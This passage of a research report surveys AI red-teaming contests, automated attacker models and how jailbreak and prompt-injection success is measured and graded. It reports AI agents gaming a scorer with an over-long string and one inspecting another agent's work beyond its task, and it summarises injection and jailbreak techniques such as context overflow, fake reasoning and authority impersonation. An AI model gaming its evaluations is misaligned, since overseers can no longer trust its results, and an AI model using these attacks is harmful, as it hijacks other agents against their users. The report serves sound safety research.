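Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, but this doesn't necessarily mean that many flaws remained undiscovered. That inference would require each success to be a different flaw that the organisers fixed at once, as in Geer's removal-capture method. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, and entrants could take a working attack to the next scenario. Several models' curves became steeper after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, when entrants may have found good templates and begun to reuse them.

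### The same attacks counted four ways

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest shows how much the count depends on what is counted. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that read a user's emails. Entrants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send another email without permission. To succeed, an entrant's email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and produce exactly the right action. The 839 entrants knew which defences they faced, and fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase succeeded.

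| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 461,640 |
| Different prompts | 208,095 |
| Groups of prompts with similar wording | 198 |
| Families of technique among successful attacks in the second phase | 12 |

The program that found the 198 groups could not place 92,615 prompts in any of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues present this as evidence of diversity, but the program compared prompts by their words, so two prompts that used the same trick in different words could look unrelated. A language model compiled the 12 families, which include false authority, social pressure and disguised text. The researchers did not check them by hand and say the list is probably incomplete. Most of the families also appear in Dziemian and colleagues' list.

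LLMail-Inject also made an unusual attempt to force entrants to find new attacks. In its second phase, from March to April 2025, a blocklist rejected earlier attacks and paraphrases of them. The updated version of Microsoft's text filter caught 68% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool but only 49% of those from the second phase. TaskTracker, a defence that checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed its task, did better on the second-phase attacks. Its version for Microsoft's Phi-4 model caught 99.8% of them, up from 88% in the first phase.

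The blocklist may therefore have pushed entrants towards new wording that a text filter could not recognise, while their attacks still affected the model in familiar ways. The organisers changed several other defences at the same time, so they can't tell how much the blocklist contributed. Nobody in the second phase beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by all the defences combined.

None of this shows whether an attack was new to the companies. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and only the company can compare them with what its staff already knew. The next contest report would be more useful if it included the number of attacks each company had not seen before, even without describing them.

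### What the prizes paid for

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, produced a technique that its organisers believed was new, and the scoring rules were a major reason. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for $37,500 in prizes. Most of the ten challenges required the model to print an exact phrase. Harder challenges earned more points, longer prompts earned fewer, and a success against ChatGPT counted double.

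In the organisers' example, an entrant beats ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 with a prompt of 500 tokens (word fragments):

score = 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000

The same prompt would score 28,500 on one of the other models. A 4,000-token prompt that worked on ChatGPT would score 36,000, so under this formula even a very long attack on ChatGPT scored more than a short one elsewhere. ChatGPT tended to add words after the required phrase, which made the answer invalid. One team solved this by padding its prompt with thousands of tokens, so that the model had room for only a few tokens in its reply. The technique, which Schulhoff and colleagues named context overflow, spread and raised the top scores.

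A criminal would rarely care whether a model added an extra sentence, so the contest's own rules created much of the need for this attack. On another challenge, the penalty for length instead led several teams to the same two-token prompt, which made the model reveal a secret key. This is rediscovery, but it is also expected when many people are trying to write the shortest prompt that works.

Prize money also affected which models entrants attacked. They sent about 277,000 practice prompts to ChatGPT and 228,000 to Google's FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize. GPT-3 received only 56,000, although it was the default model. Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques, but many came from earlier research.

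Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest had $171,800 in prizes and rewarded the number of successful breaks, speed and being first to break a model. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, anyone with a good template had hundreds of places to use it, and might have earned less by inventing a second technique than by reusing the first. According to its rules page, *Agent Red Teaming*, the contest also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most breaks. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to succeed. This is a sensible way to attract people with different backgrounds, but a beginner could win the money with a well-known attack. The rules did require variety in one category, which paid for finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, where each entrant's examples had to differ meaningfully from one another.

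LLMail-Inject gave more points for harder levels and for solving a level early. Teams that beat a language-model judge made an average of 506 attempts first, compared with 89 for teams that beat the text filter. So without the extra points, many teams might have kept attacking the easier defence.

In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 puzzles. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one puzzle. Of those 217, about 98% solved the easiest puzzle, 34% solved the last one, and 72 people solved all 11. Players mostly used known techniques, such as encoding a request or changing its format. A player who had solved a puzzle had no reason to look for a second solution, so the solve rates are little evidence of how many methods would have worked.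 Some teams solved the last puzzle without a feature that its designers had expected them to need. The designers found this blind spot because they graded the outcome rather than the method.

An entrant's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how a change of rules redirected the entrant's search for flaws in a contest at the DEF CON hacking convention. Contestants had to show that an open model behaved worse than its published description claimed. The entrant first got past the model's safeguards by switching between languages and formats, and earned a bounty. The next day the organisers added a higher tier for flaws demonstrated with hundreds of samples, and required English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. The entrant turned to legal questions, found that the model would confidently summarise laws that did not exist, and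 won the prize for best single submission. The organisers then added a warning to the model's description.

The new rules led to a more general finding than another jailbreak would have been. They also excluded the kind of multilingual attack that had already worked, for reasons unrelated to its danger.

Few contests pay for originality directly. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page announces a small exception, with four $250 prizes for the attacks that judges found most interesting. Counting breaks can be automated, but judging originality takes experts' time, and experts can reward only what looks new to them.

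### What entrants could and could not attack

The organisers decide which harmful results count, often with help from the companies being tested. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the late-2025 injection contest, which Anthropic had proposed. Entrants could score by finding unexpected ways to cause a listed harm, but not by finding an unlisted harm. Bypassing Fable 5 by asking for repairs would probably have earned nothing in such a contest.

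The tasks were also easier than real attacks in some ways. Entrants saw the conversation before they wrote the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both. But entrants controlled only one piece of text and had one turn, so they could not adapt an attack as the agent responded. The low attack success rates against the best models therefore don't cover attacks that unfold over several turns.

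Entrants also exploited the scoring, as some of Anthropic's bounty hunters had. In the 2025 agent contest, one challenge was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions prohibited. An entrant got credit by having it repeat 100 times a French word that looks almost English. Another challenge was to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but an entrant persuaded it that the insulin was ten times stronger and therefore worth the price. These tricks were ingenious, but they showed more about the judges than about the safeguard. The organisers used a stricter judge when they chose attacks for later tests.

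Contest entrants volunteer, and what they try depends on what they know. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 university students two hours each to attack a small Italian model. The students were beginners and borrowed existing methods where they could. Of 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. About half the conversations used role-play or fiction, which worked 15% of the time. Ready-made trigger phrases, which other researchers had found by automated search, had the highest success rate, 23.5%, but students tried them only 51 times.

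Gray Swan's general rules forbid entrants to share jailbreaks until it has awarded the prizes, unless a contest has different rules. This makes it more likely that two people who find the same attack did so independently. The general rules also prohibit automated tools, which real attackers can use.

Much of the evidence stays private. From the injection contest, Gray Swan published the software for running the scenarios and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. It withheld about two-thirds of the 276 Qwen attacks it had selected for reruns, and every attack that worked on Claude or GPT-5. The UK and US institutes received everything. Withholding the rest from the public protects users of the closed models, but the attacks that outsiders can study are the least likely to reveal a weakness the companies had missed. Microsoft released all the LLMail-Inject attacks, including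 the successful ones, and withheld only its commercial text filter. This was safer because the attacks were only meant to trigger a harmless email.

### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest several times since 2025, with new scenarios and newer models. On 20 October 2026 it relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which had a $300,000 prize pool, the company's largest so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

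The contest addresses one weakness of the earlier ones by having entrants attack software used in real products. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they attack production agent harnesses, which connect a model to its tools. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public Arena have guardrails. A successful attack there should be better evidence of a product's weaknesses than one against a model with its filters turned off.

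More realistic targets also require more skill. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but setting up attacks on agents takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's Discord channel has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested. The company has added lessons and permanent beginners' challenges, partly to bring in people without a technical background. But if those people all learn from the same lessons, they may all try the same attacks.

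Gray Swan invites its best performers to do paid testing. It also runs private arenas where vetted people sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. A talented outsider can therefore move from a public contest into the group of professionals that AI companies already hire, and any new technique they find there may never become public.

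## Attacks written by AI models: what they add and what they repeat

AI companies are also training models to do the work of contest entrants and hired testers. Different people may have built the attacking model and the safeguard, but the attacker may still be a modified copy of the model it attacks. Like the automated attacks in the 2025 retest, most of these attackers repeatedly propose an attack, test it, score the result and revise the attack.

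### Old ideas in new combinations

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent attack algorithms, which are programs that generate attacks. The researchers gave agents such as Claude Code a library of 33 published methods, their results, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. Most of the published methods descended from GCG and searched for a short string that would make a model produce a chosen output. An agent wrote a method, ran it, read the score and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds. The agents had white-box access to the target models.

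The agents' methods beat all the published ones. The researchers tried to get 40 requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter model from OpenAI. The best published method succeeded on 48% of them and the agents' best method on 80%. Against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, the agents' best methods made the model print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best published method did so in 82%, even after the researchers had tuned its settings. The agents had developed the methods used on Meta-SecAlign against three unrelated models, so those methods were not fitted to Meta-SecAlign.

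To find out how much the agents' results depended on the library, the researchers reran two of them with only GCG as a starting point. They measured the loss, which falls as the target model gets closer to producing the chosen string and would be zero for a perfect attack.

| Agent | Best loss with all 33 methods | Best loss with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

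Even without the library, the agents could use other people's ideas because they still had internet access. Opus found another published method online and used it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. It also found a Claude agent working on the same computers, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

*Claudini* attributes most of the agents' progress to combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings, though it doesn't count how many of the agents' methods were recombinations. In one run Claude produced 124 versions, and at least 87 of them changed only the settings of an earlier version. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again. The researchers saw no fundamental novelty in the algorithms, but they suspect their setup was partly responsible, because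 an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea.

The two best agents, Opus and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same algorithmic idea. They came from different developers, but both had started from the same library, which may explain the match.

Recombination was still enough to expose a large weakness. A developer who tested OpenAI's filter with only the published methods would have seen success rates of at most 48%, while a new combination of known parts could reach 80%. The agents' scores also needed checking, as human contestants' scores had. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by using a longer string than the rules allowed. This improved its score on the training request but not on requests it had not seen.

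Models that write attacks in ordinary language have similar limits. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, found that most methods still rely heavily on strategies guided by people, which often recycle fixed patterns. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, observe that attacking models left to find strategies by trial and error produce "a semantically limited range of successes". Their own system learns which combinations of harmful requests and tactics to give the attacking model. It produced more effective and more varied attacks than random combinations did, but the requests and tactics had been collected from many people.

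### Strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for an attacker it trained to test ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The attacker wrote prompt injections and learned from its successes and failures through reinforcement learning. Before settling on an attack, it could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over them.

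According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), its own AI attacker used new strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports". Only OpenAI has the records needed to check this claim.

OpenAI published one example, in which the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Hiding instructions in an email is a standard prompt injection, so the example doesn't show which strategies were new. OpenAI doesn't list the new strategies, give success rates or say how large the human campaign was. The discoveries still led the company to retrain the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it.

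OpenAI disclosed much more about a later attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of OpenAI's own models. It was rewarded for successful attacks, while the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses. The team included Milad Nasr, who had run the reinforcement-learning attacks in the 2025 retest, so a developer's internal testing now draws on some of the expertise behind that outside test.

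OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The paper instead describes the comparison as one of average attack success rates, so it is unclear whether the 13% represents a typical human attack or everything the entrants achieved together. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

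The best-documented candidate for a new idea is a form of fake reasoning that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". Wallace and colleagues say it was novel when they found it and that Ye and colleagues discovered it independently. The internal tester and the outsiders both rediscovered a basic idea that was already public, though GPT-Red's versions may have been more elaborate than those in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest.

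The attack was still useful to OpenAI. OpenAI reports that its success rate reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained using GPT-Red. An automated attacker can therefore expose a weakness to a known technique without anyone having to read the paper that describes it.

GPT-Red also beat a real system by impersonating someone with authority, a common trick in the human contests. The target was an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message that falsely identified the sender as a trusted administrator. The agent then cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, and GPT-Red achieved its two other goals as well.

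### Good scores on familiar attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it, so the results depend heavily on how much the test resembled the training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the late-2025 contest, rerun unchanged | 0% |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the contest scenarios | Under 4% |
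| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole task domain that OpenAI left out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the test in the last row hard. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back all agentic coding tasks. The tests in the table therefore differ in difficulty and kind of injection as well as familiarity. Still, the 0.05% figure alone greatly overstates the model's resistance. Even the hardest test included attacks written by GPT-Red, so it couldn't show how the model would do against an attacker with different habits.

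*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measures the effect of familiar material on filter models more directly. It tested ten public filters on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 newly written ones. For five of these filters, the table gives the share of prompts classified correctly.

| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts |
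|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Some of these drops reflect the mix of harmful and harmless prompts rather than unfamiliarity. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through would score worse on the new set whether or not it had seen the public prompts before. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to this, having blocked only 22% of all the harmful prompts. But the mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because its overall results imply that it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

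The new prompts were also subtler. Many presented a harmful request as business or research, and one published example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a filter could reasonably allow. Young suspects that some filters had been trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. Whatever the cause, a company that chose a filter by its score on the public prompts would have picked Qwen3Guard, which did worse on the new prompts than several filters with lower public scores.

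*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for Protect AI's detector, one of the filters in the 2025 retest. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector scored 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, which they treated as unseen. The zero probably reflects a mismatch between filter and test as well as memorisation, because the detector looks for hostile instructions and JailbreakBench is mainly a list of harmful and harmless requests. Young, however, had counted JailbreakBench among the familiar public collections. Filters differ in which prompts they were trained on, and outsiders can only guess whether a test is new to a particular filter if its developer doesn't publish the training data.

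### What an attacker gains from more rounds

Fixed prompts also can't respond to a refusal. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave AI attackers up to 15 rounds in each of 21 simulated tasks, such as getting a coding assistant to reveal another user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves. Each pairing was run five times per task, for 945 contests in total.

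| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the contests ended. A test limited to one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe.

Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three tasks to distinguish the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. So feedback mattered more than extra attempts, at least on those tasks.

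The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, because every attempt reached it as a new conversation. In another experiment, letting the defender remember those rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31% when the attacker's instructions stayed the same. A real attacker can usually open a new conversation, so the test without memory is more relevant to a public chatbot.

### Attackers from another developer

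The same 945 contests offer some evidence on whether a developer should use another company's model to attack its own. The full results show which of the 21 tasks each attacker broke at least once.

| Defender | Tasks broken by the same model | Extra tasks broken only by the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 4 |

If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 only with attacks written by GPT-5.4, it would have missed seven of the nine tasks in which the model was vulnerable. But GPT-5.4 was also the weakest attacker, with 17 wins in 315 contests, compared with 53 for Opus and 38 for Gemini. Opus broke all 11 of the extra tasks in the table, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini found no vulnerabilities in Opus that Opus had not found itself. These results suggest that using a stronger attacker helps, but not that a model is especially poor at attacking itself.

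In larger samples of 20 contests per pair, models again did well when attacking themselves. Opus and Gemini each got Opus to reveal the password 13 times. In a task where the attacker tried to get a rejected research paper accepted, attacks on Gemini succeeded 15 times when Gemini was the attacker, 11 times when Opus was, and never when GPT-5.4 was.

Small samples can also suggest blind spots that don't exist. In the original contests, Opus never persuaded any of the models playing a game merchant to give an item away, although GPT-5.4 did so in all five of its contests against Gemini. In a later experiment on the same task, Opus succeeded against Gemini in 10 of 15 contests.

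Jain and colleagues report that pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but the pool also had three times as many contests. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, and the totals show that no two attackers wrote the same successful input. Against Opus, for example, the attackers produced 15, 3 and 7 successful inputs, 25 in total. At its original success rate, Opus as the sole attacker would have produced about 45 in the same number of contests. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show that the three models produced different kinds of attack.

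To test that, researchers would need to give equally strong attackers from different developers the same number of attempts and then sort the successful attacks by technique. Jain and colleagues did not do this. Their benchmark also has some author overlap, because an OpenAI model proposed the task ideas and the researchers used OpenAI models to adjust the difficulty. They acknowledge this may have affected which weaknesses the tasks could reveal. They also note that attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so human testers can try strategies these models have learned to avoid.

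## How much of the gap comes from who wrote the attacks

A developer's blind spots are only one possible reason why an outside test breaks a safeguard after the developer's own test found nothing. The outsiders may have made more attempts, known more about the safeguard, followed different instructions, had more people or used a looser definition of success. Researchers have measured several of these effects while keeping the attackers the same, and their results show how large a gap can arise even if it makes no difference who wrote the attacks.

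In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare attack success rates to survival rates in drug trials. A higher survival rate after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one would not show that the new drug is better. Comparisons of attack success rates often have a similar mismatch. Chouldechova and colleagues ask that the two rates estimate comparable quantities and that each measure its quantity accurately. A developer's rate for one attempt per request and an outsider's rate for the best of 800 attempts do not meet the first requirement, whoever wrote the attacks.

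### Effort and knowledge of the defence

The clearest separation of causes comes from the 2025 retest of MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice. Nasr and colleagues attacked an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, in three ways:

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success against MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Static template | 35% | 23% |
| Search, without knowledge of MELON | 100% | 76% |
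| Search, with full knowledge of MELON | – | 95% |

Searching added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19. None of the three attacks came from MELON's inventors, so the total rise of 72 points does not measure the effect of authorship.

The split is approximate, because the test set had only 80 scenarios (19 points is about 15 of them) and the search gives quite different results from run to run. The split also depends on the order of the steps. Knowledge of MELON might have added much less to a static attack, because the search program needed several attempts to turn that knowledge into working text.

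Without a defence, the search broke every scenario. MELON therefore stopped it in 24% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but in only 5% when the attacker did. A defence's inventors know it better than anyone, and that knowledge should make their own test harsher than an outsider's. If their test is milder, they probably searched less hard or had some other disadvantage that outweighed their knowledge.

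Effort can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna, a small open model. One rewrites a request repeatedly, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in layers of fiction. Rewriting led by 32 points when it could produce up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When both could produce five, rewriting trailed by 50. They had also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of answers.

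In another experiment, the researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, in their original wording, with no attack added. When they sampled one answer per request, none of the study's three graders counted a success. When they sampled 100, one grader, a language model with written scoring criteria, counted a success for half of the requests. That figure may be too high, because some of the answers were incoherent and picking the best of 100 gives a grader many chances to make a mistake. Even so, using identical prompts, a developer who asked once could have reported a 0% success rate, while an outsider who asked 100 times could have reported 50%.

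### The testers' instructions

Insiders and outsiders also rarely receive the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never defined a harmful answer, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

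They then tested how much the differences matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had an AI model adapt them to different harms. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting versions and refined them with PAIR, the automated rewriting method. With five open models as targets, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

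| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the target harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% most specific |

The researchers controlled only the last of these features directly. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so another difference between the five exercises could explain part of their apparent effect. The attacker was an AI model, and an experienced person might ignore a bad instruction that a model would follow.

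The area of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. A developer who asks insiders to look for one kind of harm and outsiders to look for another could easily mistake the effect of the harm for a difference between the testers. For example, most testers of Claude Fable 5's safeguards received a list of offensive tasks, and that list may be a better explanation for why they missed the repair bypass than who employed them.

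### The number of attackers

Anthropic's private bounty of 2024 found no universal jailbreak, and its public demo in February 2025 found one. Anthropic counted 183 active participants in the bounty, and the demo had 339. Suppose that each person in both groups had the same 1 in 339 chance of success. The probability that a group of n people finds nothing is then

(1 − 1/339)ⁿ

A group of 183 people would find nothing about 58% of the time, and a team of ten about 97% of the time. Even a second group of 339 would find nothing 37% of the time. Chance alone would therefore often produce a bounty in which nobody succeeds followed by a demo that someone breaks, even if the two groups of testers had the same ideas.

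The calculation assumes that everyone was equally skilled and worked independently, and that both groups attacked the same system. None of these assumptions is quite true. The bounty's prototype was much stricter than the demo's classifiers, which makes an empty bounty more likely than 58%. Anthropic selected the bounty's participants from applicants, and if they were more skilled than the public, an empty bounty becomes less likely. The demo's winning entry came from a team of two, so not everyone worked independently.

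A single success is also weak evidence about the underlying rate. The 95% confidence interval for one success among 339 people is about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 61. Across that range, the chance that none of 183 people succeeds falls from 99% to 5%.

Hours may be a better unit of comparison than people. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the bounty's estimated 4,720 hours would have produced none about 28% of the time, or between 13% and 42% across the range of hours that Sharma and colleagues give for the bounty. The bounty's lack of a universal jailbreak is somewhat more surprising when measured by hours than by people, but it still isn't strong evidence that the groups differed.

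The choice of unit matters even more for a small internal team. Ten people working full time for eight weeks put in 3,200 hours. If success depends on hours alone, their chance of finding nothing falls from 97% to 42%. If it depends on someone happening to have the right idea, extra weeks help much less. The number of people seemed to matter in the contest in the 2025 retest, where all participants together did better than the best individual.

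### Attackers who grade their own work

People who invent attacks also test their own work, and their mistakes tend to make a safeguard look worse than it is. In 2023, researchers reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and found that although GPT-4 didn't refuse, its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

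To measure how common this problem was, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared those ratings with the scores of automated graders. They also built a grader of their own, StrongREJECT, which scores an answer as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An answer that avoids refusing but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero.

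| Grader | Average error against people's ratings | Agreement with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's grader | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

In the last column, 1 would mean the same ranking and −1 the reverse. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. Souly and colleagues were also testing their own product, StrongREJECT, but HarmBench, which another team built, did nearly as well, so the basic finding doesn't depend on trusting StrongREJECT.

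"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" used the StrongREJECT benchmark to score 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests. Most scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them. A few, including PAIR, produced useful answers. The best jailbreak for each request nearly always got a full score, so someone who tried all 37 could still break the models easily.

In 2026, results still depended on the choice of grader. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four less common languages, including Scots Gaelic, and tested three small models. A search for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, a trained classifier in 62.7%, and a language model following StrongREJECT's criteria in 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they checked only translated the request back into English. The strictest grader varied by attack. For DeepInception, another attack,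 the trained classifier counted no successes, while the language model following StrongREJECT's criteria counted 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the graders against people's ratings, so their study shows how much the graders disagree but not which one was right.

Scoring an outside attack this way could count it as a success even though the safeguard held. If the developer's grader also misses partial answers, both errors widen the gap, which can be large even if both sides tried the same attacks.

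### Correct answers after a jailbreak

A detailed, confident answer can still be wrong, and few graders know enough to notice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. For a Claude model they left the existing safeguards alone and reworded harmless sums to be about things like bombs. They defined the tax as the share of accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

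tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

Accuracy after the jailbreak was calculated only from questions the model answered, so a jailbreak that rarely worked could still have a low jailbreak tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of school mathematics questions right. The PAIR jailbreak cut that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave about 8% right. Another jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear link to how good the answers were. On the Claude model, PAIR succeeded in over 99% of cases, and the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

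Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, and developers can use this loss to argue that an outsider's success matters less than it seems. Anthropic did so when two attacks on its classifiers lowered a model's science score. A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weakened that argument. It tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length.

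Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between small and large Llama models. The attacks may explain the difference, because 19 of Anthropic's 28 attacks used ciphers, which stronger models can decode more reliably. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking the question with each jailbreak and used the best one, as a determined attacker would. But their benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the average loss was 40% in an early test on a longer task. They recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making the answers worse.

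### Which results reach the public

Selective publication can make outside tests look better than inside tests even if both are equally good. Suppose developers build 100 defences, and an inside test and an outside test would each expose a serious flaw in half of them, independently. The developers drop the 50 defences that fail their own test and publish the other 50. Outsiders then break 25 of those. Readers see these 25 cases in which outsiders found a flaw that insiders had missed, but not the 25 in which insiders found a flaw that outsiders would have missed, because those defences were never published.

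The order of testing has a similar effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an internal team can go first and guide the outsiders. But if the developer first repairs the flaws its own team finds, outsiders can only find flaws that insiders missed. To learn whether outsiders would have missed what insiders found, the developer would have to let outsiders attack the unrepaired version.

Attackers have little reason to write a paper about a defence they couldn't break, though some failed attacks do become public. Two of the nine image defences in the 2018 retest held up, and 35 of the 49 image models tested with AutoAttack in 2020 lost less than 10 points. Failed attacks on language models appear more often in developers' own documents, such as Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

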